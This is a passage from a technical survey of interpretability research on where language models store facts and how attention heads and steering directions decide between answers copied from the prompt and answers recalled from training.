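Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, where the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring vectors helped most at the last position of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising because the answer comes from that position. At the subject's last token, restoring the residual stream after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, while restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Hase and colleagues explain that experimenters usually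 restore several adjacent layers at once, so the method can identify a region of the network but not a single layer.

These figures don't show whether the restored vector contains the fact or only identifies the subject. To test this, Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration while holding the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such change. This suggests that a vector from a low layer identifies the Space Needle and the MLP layers above it add what the model has learned about it, while a vector from a higher layer already includes that information.

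### From the subject to the answer

The MLP layers at "Needle" can't use the later part of the sentence, which calls for a city, because a transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) investigates how the model then reaches a single answer. Based on about 1,200 questions that GPT-2 XL answered correctly and a similar number for GPT-J, the paper proposes that recall happens in three stages.

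In the first stage, the early layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. To measure this, the researchers decoded the vector with the logit lens, took the top 50 tokens, and calculated the share that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject after removing common words. For "Iron Man" the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of the early MLP layers to zero reduced it by about 88% on average, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

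Next, information about the relation reaches the last position of the prompt. Geva and colleagues found this by stopping the last position from attending to certain words across a window of 9 layers in GPT-2 XL or 5 in GPT-J. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and the drop occurred in earlier layers than when they blocked the subject. In an example from Huang and colleagues, "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", no word in the prompt states the relation, so the model has to infer from the examples that it should give a nationality and then retrieve Curie's from its weights.

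In the last stage, attention heads at the final position read the subject's enriched vector and extract the answer. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. The model's eventual answer was the top token in at least one layer's attention output for 68.2% of the questions, and in at least one layer's MLP output for 31.3%. Just before attention promoted the answer to first place, it ranked on average only about 1,000th among the tokens decoded from the subject's vector, so the heads do more than pass on the subject's most prominent attribute.

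Extraction also depends on the earlier enrichment. When the researchers gave the heads the subject's vector from an early layer, the rate of extraction fell by up to 50%. The main weakness of these measurements is that they rely on the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that it explains the whole increase in subject-related tokens. The attention-blocking figures don't depend on the logit lens, although a word's information can still reach the last position through layers outside the blocked window.

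### Why "attention copies, MLP layers recall" is too simple

Recall therefore ends much as copying does, with a head at the last position attending to an earlier token and raising the logit of a word. If the prompt includes a document that says "The capital of France is Tokyo", a head can attend to "Tokyo" and promote "Tokyo", whereas without the document, a head can attend to "France" and promote "Paris". Distinguishing recall from copying requires knowing which position the head attended to and how the token there relates to the promoted word.

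Attention heads may also store some facts. In the table *T* from the previous section, a copying head has large entries on the diagonal, but a head that recalls capitals should have a large entry in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris". Geva and colleagues (2023) looked for such entries in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Among the cases where attention extracted the answer, some head had the answer among the ten largest entries in the row of one of the subject's tokens in 30.2% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 39.3% for GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL these entries were spread over 150 heads, and the heads involved most often encoded hundreds of them. The table is an approximation, because in use the heads read enriched vectors and not the initial ones, but the result is strong evidence that MLP layers are not the only place where facts are stored.

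Enrichment may also explain why He and colleagues got the answer "George" from a prompt containing only "Orwell". If the vector at "Orwell" already encodes the author's first name, a late head that reads it could promote either name. The head would be reading from the position of a prompt word, where the model had already added information from its weights.

### Several partial answers that add up

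Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argue in *Summing Up The Facts* that the answer is usually the sum of several contributions, none of which needs to be sufficient alone. The three-stage account can obscure this by suggesting that one head delivers the answer. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B and prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". A head's contribution to a logit is a sum over the positions it attends to, so they could measure separately how much came from the subject's tokens and how much from the words for the relation.

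A head counts as a subject head if it draws more than ten times as much of its contribution to the correct answer from the subject as from the relation. These heads extract facts about the subject whatever the question is. One promotes "basketball" even when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads draw more than ten times as much from the relation as from the subject. When the question calls for a country, they promote many countries, and the correct one no more than the others. The MLP layers at the last position have much the same effect. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation, and tend to promote the correct answer over others.

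Suppose the subject heads together add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads and MLP layers together add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". Each group raises two words equally, so neither can single out "Italy" on its own. Combined, they give "Italy" a logit of 4 and the other two words a logit of 2 each. If these are the only three words, "Italy" has a probability of 79%.

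The evidence for this is fairly direct, since the logits are a sum of such contributions, apart from the effect of layer normalisation. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the top relation heads, the model's performance did not fall on average, which supports their claim that these heads don't depend on the subject. But the dataset was small and hand-written, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the top ten tokens, though it usually came first. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Splitting contributions by position is also less informative in longer prompts, because earlier layers may already have moved information between tokens.

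Copying and recall may share some of the components that promote an answer, which would make the answer's source harder to trace. An attention head that promotes every country could make "Italy" more likely whether the model takes it from a document or from its weights. A large contribution from such a head would be weak evidence of which source supplied the answer.

The recall circuit runs only from the subject to the attribute. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the reversal curse, in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Strengthening a head that reads A and promotes B does not help the model recall A from B.

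### Features for familiar names

Models also seem to have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about an entity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Javier Ferrando, Oscar Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active for names the model could recall facts about, and others that were active for names it didn't recognise. Steering with these features could make a chat model refuse questions about well-known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which suggests that the chat model's later training used an existing signal. The features also affected the attention of the heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the last position, so they appear to influence recall as well as refusal.

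*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. Asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball, but it declines to name a sport for the made-up Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

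The Batkin example shows that this familiarity signal can be active even when the model has no fact to recall. A familiar name in a document could also trigger it when the model copies its answer from the document, so familiarity could confound classifiers that try to detect whether an answer was copied or recalled.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used model editing to confirm what causal tracing had found. If a middle MLP layer stores the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, changing that layer's weights should be able to replace Seattle with Paris. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer's second matrix *W* as a memory. It finds the pattern of hidden activations *k*\* that the subject produces at its last token, and a layer output *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that *k*\* retrieves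 *v*\*, with as little effect as possible on other keys:

*W*′ = *W* + Λ (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

*C* summarises how keys are distributed in a sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to the difference between the desired output *v*\* and the current output *Wk*\*.

In tests on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answer should not have changed, the old answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token around layer 18, within the region that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues concluded that they had found both where and how the model stores facts.

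Hase and colleagues objected that this agreement holds only on average. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and checked whether editing worked better at the layers where tracing had found that fact. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was weakly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for editing this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results brought this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that such methods normally edit, but editing within that range still worked.

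A ceiling effect may explain some of this. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Failures at the last layer therefore probably account for most of the variation that the choice of layer explains, and there was little else for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues report the same lack of a relationship with other editing methods, measures of success and models, so a ceiling in one measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

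A better reply is that editing and tracing measure different things. An edit only has to make the model produce a new answer, and adding a strong enough vector to the residual stream can do that without changing whatever stored the old one. Chughtai and colleagues cite a similar critique, that ROME may just be inserting a "loud" fact. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 6 is no evidence that the original fact was stored there.

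Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task designed to resemble tracing more closely, in which they changed the weights so that the model would give the true answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing results did relate to success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. They still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to locate information, but their results undermine the use of a successful edit as proof of where the information was.

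### Tests on newer models

Most of these experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether the findings hold for other model families. They used 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 100 facts that the model could complete correctly, and focused mainly on the subject's last token. In GPT and Llama models, restoring the outputs of early MLP layers had a strong effect, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had a strong effect too.

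Choe and colleagues then restored the subject's vector but held either the attention output or the MLP output at its corrupted value, in the layers where that component had shown the most concentrated effect. The percentages, rounded to whole numbers, show how much of the restoration effect this removed:

| Model | MLP held at corrupted value | Attention held at corrupted value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
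| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By this measure, MLP layers matter far more than attention in all four models, including the two expected to differ. The result reversed again in a third experiment, which set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. Removing early attention greatly reduced this count in the Qwen and DeepSeek models. Choe and colleagues trust this experiment more because, they argue, information can bypass a single blocked attention layer. They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

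That conclusion seems too strong. Names often consist of several tokens, and information about the earlier tokens can reach the last one only through attention. Without early attention, the model may not connect the final piece of "Needle" to "Space Needle", and would then fail to recall the facts wherever they are stored. Choe and colleagues themselves say that one possible cause of the differences between model families is how the models split subjects into tokens.

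The pattern also varies within families. In the zeroing experiment, Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention and Llama-3.1-8B on early MLP layers, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. On the evidence so far, early processing at the subject's last token matters in all these families, but it is unclear how attention and MLP layers divide the work. Choe and colleagues concentrated on that token, so their experiments provide much less evidence about whether attention heads in the newer models extract the answer at the prompt's last position, as they do in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

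## What happens inside the model when the prompt contradicts what it learned?

When a document says that the capital of France is Tokyo, copying promotes "Tokyo" and recall promotes "Paris", and the answer depends on which word has the higher logit. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 traced the gap between the two logits to individual parts of the model, and each found attention heads that favoured one source over the other. Later work confirmed many of the measurements but also found that a head's effect can change with the topic or wording of the prompt, which makes its activity a less reliable sign of where an answer came from.

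### Splitting the gap between two answers

Since each logit is a sum of contributions from the heads, the MLP layers and the initial vector, the gap Δ = logit("Tokyo") − logit("Paris") splits up in the same way. Dividing it like this is called logit attribution. Positive contributions favour the document's answer and negative ones the remembered answer, as in this invented example:

| Component | Added to "Tokyo" | Added to "Paris" | Contribution to Δ |
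|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head | 3.0 | 0 | +3.0 |
| Recall head | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Suppression head | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| MLP layers | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 4.2 | +0.3 |

If no other words compete, the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 57%. The recall head and the suppression head both make "Paris" more likely, but only the recall head raises its logit; the suppression head lowers the logit of "Tokyo". If an experimenter doubles the suppression head's output and nothing else changes, Δ falls to −0.7 and the probability of "Paris" rises to 67%, although its logit is still 4.2. An intervention can therefore produce more correct answers without increasing recall.

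The MLP layers contribute almost nothing to Δ because they raise both words' scores by similar amounts. They could still be why both words outrank the rest of the vocabulary. Attribution also measures only direct effects, so researchers usually then intervene on the heads it identifies.

### One head for capital cities

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 62,992 prompts. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland, without specifying whether to answer from the prompt or from memory. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each name occurs in it. The models gave the memorised answer more often when the country was common in that text, and repeated the false city less often when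 that city was common. Larger models also gave memorised answers more often.

To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues applied logit attribution to Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, using 100 prompts on which the model had repeated the false city and 100 on which it had given the memorised one. They then rescaled the strongest candidates' value vectors, which carry the information a head moves. The most effective head to rescale was head 7 in layer 15 (L15H7). Across the whole dataset, multiplying its value vectors by −0.7 increased the share of answers that matched the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%.

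Interventions to favour memorised answers had much weaker effects. Strengthening head L15H7 raised the share of memorised answers to only 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, since MLP layers also seem to store facts.

Multiplying the head's contribution by −0.7 reverses it, whereas multiplying by 0 would have removed it. A head that normally raises "Warsaw" therefore lowers it instead. The experiment shows that L15H7 can strongly influence the answer, but not that the head was responsible for the memorised answers the model gave before the intervention.

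L15H7 also seems to specialise in geography. The researchers broke its output-value matrix into its strongest directions and decoded each into words, many of which were geographical. They then applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a dataset of true and false statements on many topics. Memorised answers and answers from the prompt both became less common, and more answers matched neither source. High activity in this head could therefore mean that a question is about geography, whether or not the model recalls the answer.

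### Heads that suppress copying

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used facts from CounterFact to test GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 prompts each, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small completed 96% of its prompts with the false answer.

In GPT-2 small, attention layers contributed more to the gap between the two answers than MLP layers did, and nearly all of the gap arose after the first five layers. Several heads, including L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10, strongly favoured the false answer. L10H7 and L11H10 supplied about 70% of the total contribution against the false answer.

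All these heads attended mainly to the false answer in the prompt, "Google". L10H7 and L11H10 lowered the logit of "Google", which favoured the correct answer, "Apple", only indirectly. Ablating both heads reduced the share of correct answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

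Attention to a word in the document is poor evidence of copying, since a head can attend to the word and suppress it. The head's contribution to the logits distinguishes copying from suppression. But a contribution that favours the correct answer isn't evidence of recall, because the head may only be lowering the alternative's logit.

Two reproductions, both from the University of Amsterdam and sharing an author, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found an error in the original data. The prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model could complete without the false statement, but GPT-2 small ranked the correct word first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B for 9,137. After correcting this, Dotsinski and colleagues still obtained the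 main results in both models.

The dataset also has a flaw that matters more for separating copying from recall. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the correct answer. A prompt about the developer of "Microsoft Office 2007", for example, already includes "Microsoft", so the model can copy the answer instead of recalling it. Campregher and colleagues separated these prompts from the rest and multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by ten. GPT-2 small then gave the correct answer on 71% of the prompts that contained it but only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the correct answer nor the false one.

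Much of the apparent recall in GPT-2 small was therefore probably copying from a different word in the prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, whose dataset has fewer such prompts, the intervention raised the share of correct answers from about 30% to about 40% when the answer wasn't in the subject's name. This is stronger evidence that suppressing the false answer can lead the model to give a recalled one instead.

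Campregher and colleagues also tested whether the heads suppress only false statements. They replaced each false statement in the prompt with the true one, such as that Apple developed the iPhone, and had the model complete the same sentence. Strengthening the heads made correct answers less common. GPT-2 small was correct less than 90% of the time with a multiplier of five and less than 70% with a multiplier of ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% with a multiplier of ten, usually because it continued with "the" or "also".

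The heads thus suppress copying in general, as McDougall and colleagues had earlier argued for L10H7. A strong output from L10H7 suggests that the prompt contains a word the model might copy, but it does not show whether the model copied it, and it is not directly related to recall.

The specialised heads were much harder to find in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that contributed strongly to the false answer. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the correct answer, had only a mild effect, with correct answers rising from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism is spread over more heads in this model or whether their method, which relies on the logit lens, misses the important ones.

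They also changed the second half of the prompt from an unfinished sentence to a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" This change alone raised GPT-2 small's share of correct answers from 5% to 49.8%. Strengthening the two heads with the original wording had raised it to 46.2%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the researchers filtered the two sets of prompts separately. With both changes together, 94% of the answers that matched either source were correct. But nearly a third of all answers matched neither, so the model was correct on about 64% of the prompts.

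### Pruning memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) report the largest effects in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. Like Yu and colleagues, they gave models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. They first studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by blocking attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt.

When GPT-2 XL answered with the memorised capital, blocking attention to the false city made that answer more probable, but blocking attention to the country's name inside the false statement made the true capital less probable. The model was apparently using that mention of the country to recall the true capital. So even an attention head that reads from the document and promotes the final answer may be taking part in recall.

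In another test, the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about a country's capital, and GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. The blocking results suggest that it copied the capital from the true statement and no longer extracted it from the country's name. Its stored knowledge may still have influenced which statement it copied. An answer that matches the model's stored knowledge can therefore be copied from the prompt, even when the prompt also contradicts that knowledge.

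Jin and colleagues then looked for individual heads that favour the memorised answer (memory heads) or the prompt's answer (context heads). They scored the heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one head's effect. For context heads it works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Replace the false city with a marker for an unknown word, run the prompt again and save the outputs.
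3. Rerun the original prompt with the chosen head's output from step 2, while holding every other head at its output from step 1.

The resulting change in the gap between the two answers is the head's score. Because the other heads can't react, their responses don't affect it. The researchers then pruned the heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use, by setting those heads' outputs to zero. The table shows results for capitals in three of the eight models:

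| Model | Memorised answers, before → after pruning for memory | Answers from the prompt, before → after pruning for the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% → 97.9% | 40.8% → 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% → 93.3% | 62.5% → 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3% → 98.1% | 53.7% → 97.4% |

Averaged over all eight models, pruning raised memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7% and answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

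The heads chosen on capitals also worked on official languages, countries and continents, though often less well. Pruning heads to favour memory raised GPT-2 XL's memorised answers from 42.2% to 74.4% on languages, but GPT-J's only from 54.0% to 58.9% on countries. All four topics are geographical, and Yu and colleagues' memory head was geographical too, so these tests can't establish Jin and colleagues' conclusion that they found universal memory heads and context heads. A more informative test used general questions with retrieved passages. Pruning to favour the prompt improved a measure of correct answers on that test by 6.2% on average, which suggests that the effect of context heads extends beyond geography.

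The pruning results are good evidence that groups of heads affect which source a model follows, but weaker evidence for a signature. Removing a head shows how the answer changes without it, whereas a signature requires the head's ordinary activity to differ according to the source of the answer. Jin and colleagues provide some evidence of such a difference. They took the top 5% of heads of each type and checked which word each head promoted most. The two groups differed clearly in how often that word was the memorised answer or the prompt's answer. The researchers acknowledge that these heads may also have other functions.

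### Heads that serve both sources

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) challenges the division of heads into memory heads and context heads. It argues that the same component can contribute both contextual and parametric knowledge, which it calls "superposition". According to the summary of its findings in *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The effect of intervening on several heads together also isn't always the sum of their separate effects. A head's label from one set of prompts may therefore be wrong for another.

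Head L10H0 in GPT-2 small probably helps both to copy from the prompt and to recall from the weights, though the evidence for each comes from separate studies. Ortu and colleagues list it among the heads that promote the false answer from the prompt. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that it also takes part in recall. When the model names a country's capital, L10H0 carries the country's name to the last position, where other components can use it, but the head's own weights don't map countries to capitals. L10H0 is also active in tasks that the model can solve only from the prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) classes it as a name-mover head, along with the three other heads named above as favouring the false answer.

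A head that moves information from whatever it attends to could serve either source. Suppose such a head raises "Tokyo" when it reads "Tokyo", and raises "Paris" when it reads the vector at "France", where earlier layers have added facts about the country. It adds three times its attention weight to the corresponding word's logit. With attention weights of 0.7 on "Tokyo" and 0.2 on "France", it contributes 3 × (0.7 − 0.2) = +1.5 to Δ. If a small change in the prompt swaps the two attention weights, it contributes −1.5. The head's trained weights are the same in both cases and its output may be just as strong, so the strength of its activity wouldn't be enough to identify the source. This is only one way a head's role could switch, and it may not explain the cases that Li and colleagues found.

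An attention head's role can also depend on the topic. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that L24H5 favoured the prompt's answer when the answer was a location and the memorised one when it was a language. Its average contribution to the gap was 0.03, but its standard deviation across prompts was 0.78. Most of these studies select heads by their average effect, which would miss this one. The most influential heads in GPT-2 small varied in strength between topics but always favoured the same source. Campregher and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that heads specialise more in larger models, though they compared only two models from different families.

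In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja and colleagues (2025) divide heads more clearly into in-context heads, which process instructions and retrieve information from the prompt, and parametric heads, which hold knowledge about entities. They use these groups to trace the source of an answer. Both accounts could hold, because a head can belong clearly to one group on average and still act differently on some prompts, and averages over many heads may be stable even when individual heads are not. Role switching is mainly a problem for methods that treat the activity of one head, or of a fixed list of heads, as a sign of the answer's source on every prompt. A probe trained on many heads at once could in principle account for the switching.

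### When the prompt wins

If heads can change roles when the prompt changes, the choice of test prompts matters a lot. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' behavioural experiments on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models again tended to give more memorised answers. On prompts about capitals, the correlation between model size and memorised answers was 0.48. The trend was much stronger in some families than in others.

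The effect of frequency was less general. In 17 of the 31 models, a common country name clearly shifted the model towards the memorised answer. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts well. They also note that their frequency estimates come from general word counts, which may not match the training data.

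A floor effect is another possible explanation. With the standard question, these two models gave the memorised capital on only 0.0% and 2.1% of prompts, which left almost no variation for frequency to explain. Both models could still recall the capitals. When the prompt contained the same false statement but ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the equivalent for another country), they gave the memorised answer on 95.0% and 95.2% of prompts. The paper's abstract gives 80 percentage points as the largest effect of wording, but its detailed results include this 95-point difference in Qwen3-14B.

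Other studies also found large effects of wording:

| Model | Change to the prompt | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Dotsinski and colleagues) | Unfinished sentence replaced by a question | 5.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 2 7B (Jin and colleagues) | False statement rewritten as a longer document | 46.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-14B (Fouilhé and colleagues) | Question replaced by the "Of course" sentence | 0.0% | 95.0% |

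The direction of these effects is hard to predict. Llama 2 7B almost stopped following the false claim when the claim appeared in a longer document. But when Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-sentence claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models they tested followed it more often.

Even irrelevant text can have a large effect on how often a model answers from the prompt. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of answers from the prompt from 29% to 93%. Moving this text in front of the false statement lowered the share to about 41%. In the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3, however, inserting text between the statement and the question lowered the share by 38.8 points.

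Training the base models further also had inconsistent effects. On capitals, it increased memorised answers by an average of 41.4 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct models and reduced them by 10.0 points in Qwen3. Fouilhé and colleagues gave all the models plain text without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so these figures may not reflect how the chat models behave in ordinary use.

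These results matter when labeling answers by source for a probe. With the standard question, Qwen3-14B would supply almost no examples of recall. If those examples came from the "Of course" prompts instead, the source of the answer would almost always match the wording, and a probe could score well by detecting the wording alone. Some apparent preferences for the prompt also reflect missing knowledge. GPT-2 models, and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, couldn't name the author of any book in the test set even without a false statement, so when they repeated a false author, the prompt didn't override a recalled answer.

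*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that the deployed models it tested also switched between the prompt and their own knowledge depending on the situation. It distinguishes between a document presented on its own, a document that contradicts an answer the model has already given, and a task that specifies which source to use. When a single false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model first answered from its own knowledge and then saw the same sentence, these figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The second prompt also announced that a new source disagreed, so the earlier answer may not account for the whole drop.

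In this second situation, all five models tested were less likely to follow the document on popular facts, as measured by Wikipedia page views. With the document alone, popularity made little difference in four of the five, perhaps because those four followed the document almost every time.

Instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to rely only on the document, they followed it almost every time. That fell to between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when the prompt told them to use their own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata measured only outputs, so these results don't show whether the models contain memory heads or context heads, or how an instruction would affect those heads.

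## Is there a single internal switch between copying and recall?

Many attention heads affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from its weights, and some favor the prompt's answer on one input and the recalled answer on another. These heads could still all depend on a single number, computed in earlier layers, that determines which source the model uses. To find such a number, researchers look for a direction in the residual stream, a unit vector *u*, and measure the activation *h* along it as *u* · *h*. Changing one such value can switch a large share of a model's answers from one source to the other, but there is much less evidence that such a value ordinarily determines the source.

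### A direction that responds to instructions

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples to reliably answer from whichever source the prompt specified. Each prompt contained a false passage, a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. For example, the passage might state that the capital of France is London. The model passed a pair of prompts only if it answered "Paris" when told to ignore the context and "London" when told to listen only to it.

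They then swapped attention outputs between the two prompts of a pair, at the last position only. Swapping the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the model's choice of source, whichever source it had been using. When the swap made the model follow the passage, "London" became likely only after layer 24. Layers 12 to 16 therefore probably pass on the choice of source, and later layers retrieve the answer.

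To reduce this choice to one number, the researchers edited the residual stream after layer 16:

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*) *u* + (*u* · *g*) *u*

Here *h* is the vector at the last position and *g* is the corresponding vector from the prompt with the opposite instruction. The edit replaces only the value along *u*. The researchers fitted *u* so that this edit would make the model give the other prompt's answer.

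For the main test, Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along the direction by hand, to 6 for answers from the passage and −6 for answers from the weights. The trained model passed 83% of pairs this way, compared with 95% with written instructions. The chat model without the extra training passed 73% using the same direction, far more than with written instructions. The base model passed none without examples, but with ten worked examples in the prompt it did better than the trained model. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

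They also compared versions of Llama with and without the extra training. Versions that followed the instructions better had values along *u* that were further apart under the two instructions (a correlation of 0.908). This suggests that the direction plays some part in how the model follows the instructions. The researchers leave open whether it also affects other kinds of instruction-following, so it may not be specific to choosing a source. The control worked better when the model could copy the answer directly than when it had to use a false statement in a calculation.

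### Features that differ between copying and recall

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, showed models passages that contradicted a memorised answer, without telling them which source to use. They sorted the runs by which answer the model gave. A sparse autoencoder rewrote each activation at the last position as a list of feature strengths, and the researchers kept the features whose strengths had the highest mutual information with the model's choice. They called a feature a context feature if it was stronger on average when the model followed the passage, and a memory feature if it was weaker.

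Their method, SpARE, weakens one group and strengthens the other. Suppose the aim is a memorised answer. If *z* is a feature's current strength and *m* is its average strength in the runs of its own type, the method computes:

amount to remove from a context feature = min(*z*, *m*)

amount to add to a memory feature = max(*m* − *z*, 0)

A context feature with a strength of 2 and an average of 3 loses 2, so it never becomes negative. A memory feature with a strength of 1 and an average of 4 gains 3, which brings it up to its average. The method turns these changes back into a vector, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the original activation. The table shows the share of each type of answer on NQSwap, a set of questions paired with altered passages:

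| Model | Memorised answers, before → after steering to memory | Answers from the passage, before → after steering to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6% → 47.5% | 42.7% → 77.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.2% → 43.8% | 41.7% → 69.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.3% → 44.1% | 46.0% → 73.8% |

SpARE had the largest effect in the middle layers. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers edited layers 13 to 16, close to where Minder and colleagues found their direction in Llama 3.1. But SpARE changes many features in several layers, so its success is weaker evidence for a single switch.

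One control experiment counts against a simple switch. When Zhao and colleagues removed the context features without adding memory features, the models gave neither the passage's answer nor the memorised one. If the features only switched the model between two available answers, removing the context features should have produced the memorised answer. Adding memory features without removing context features gave worse results than no steering.

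Steering towards memory also made it harder for a classifier to detect that the passage contradicted what the model had learned. Steering may therefore work partly by weakening the signal of the contradiction that reaches later layers, rather than by changing how those layers resolve it.

### The arbitration vector

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, argue that it is easier to make a model copy than to make it recall. They tested three small instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 2B, T5Gemma 2B and OLMo 2 1B. The prompt told the models to copy the answer from the passage if it was there and otherwise to use their own knowledge.

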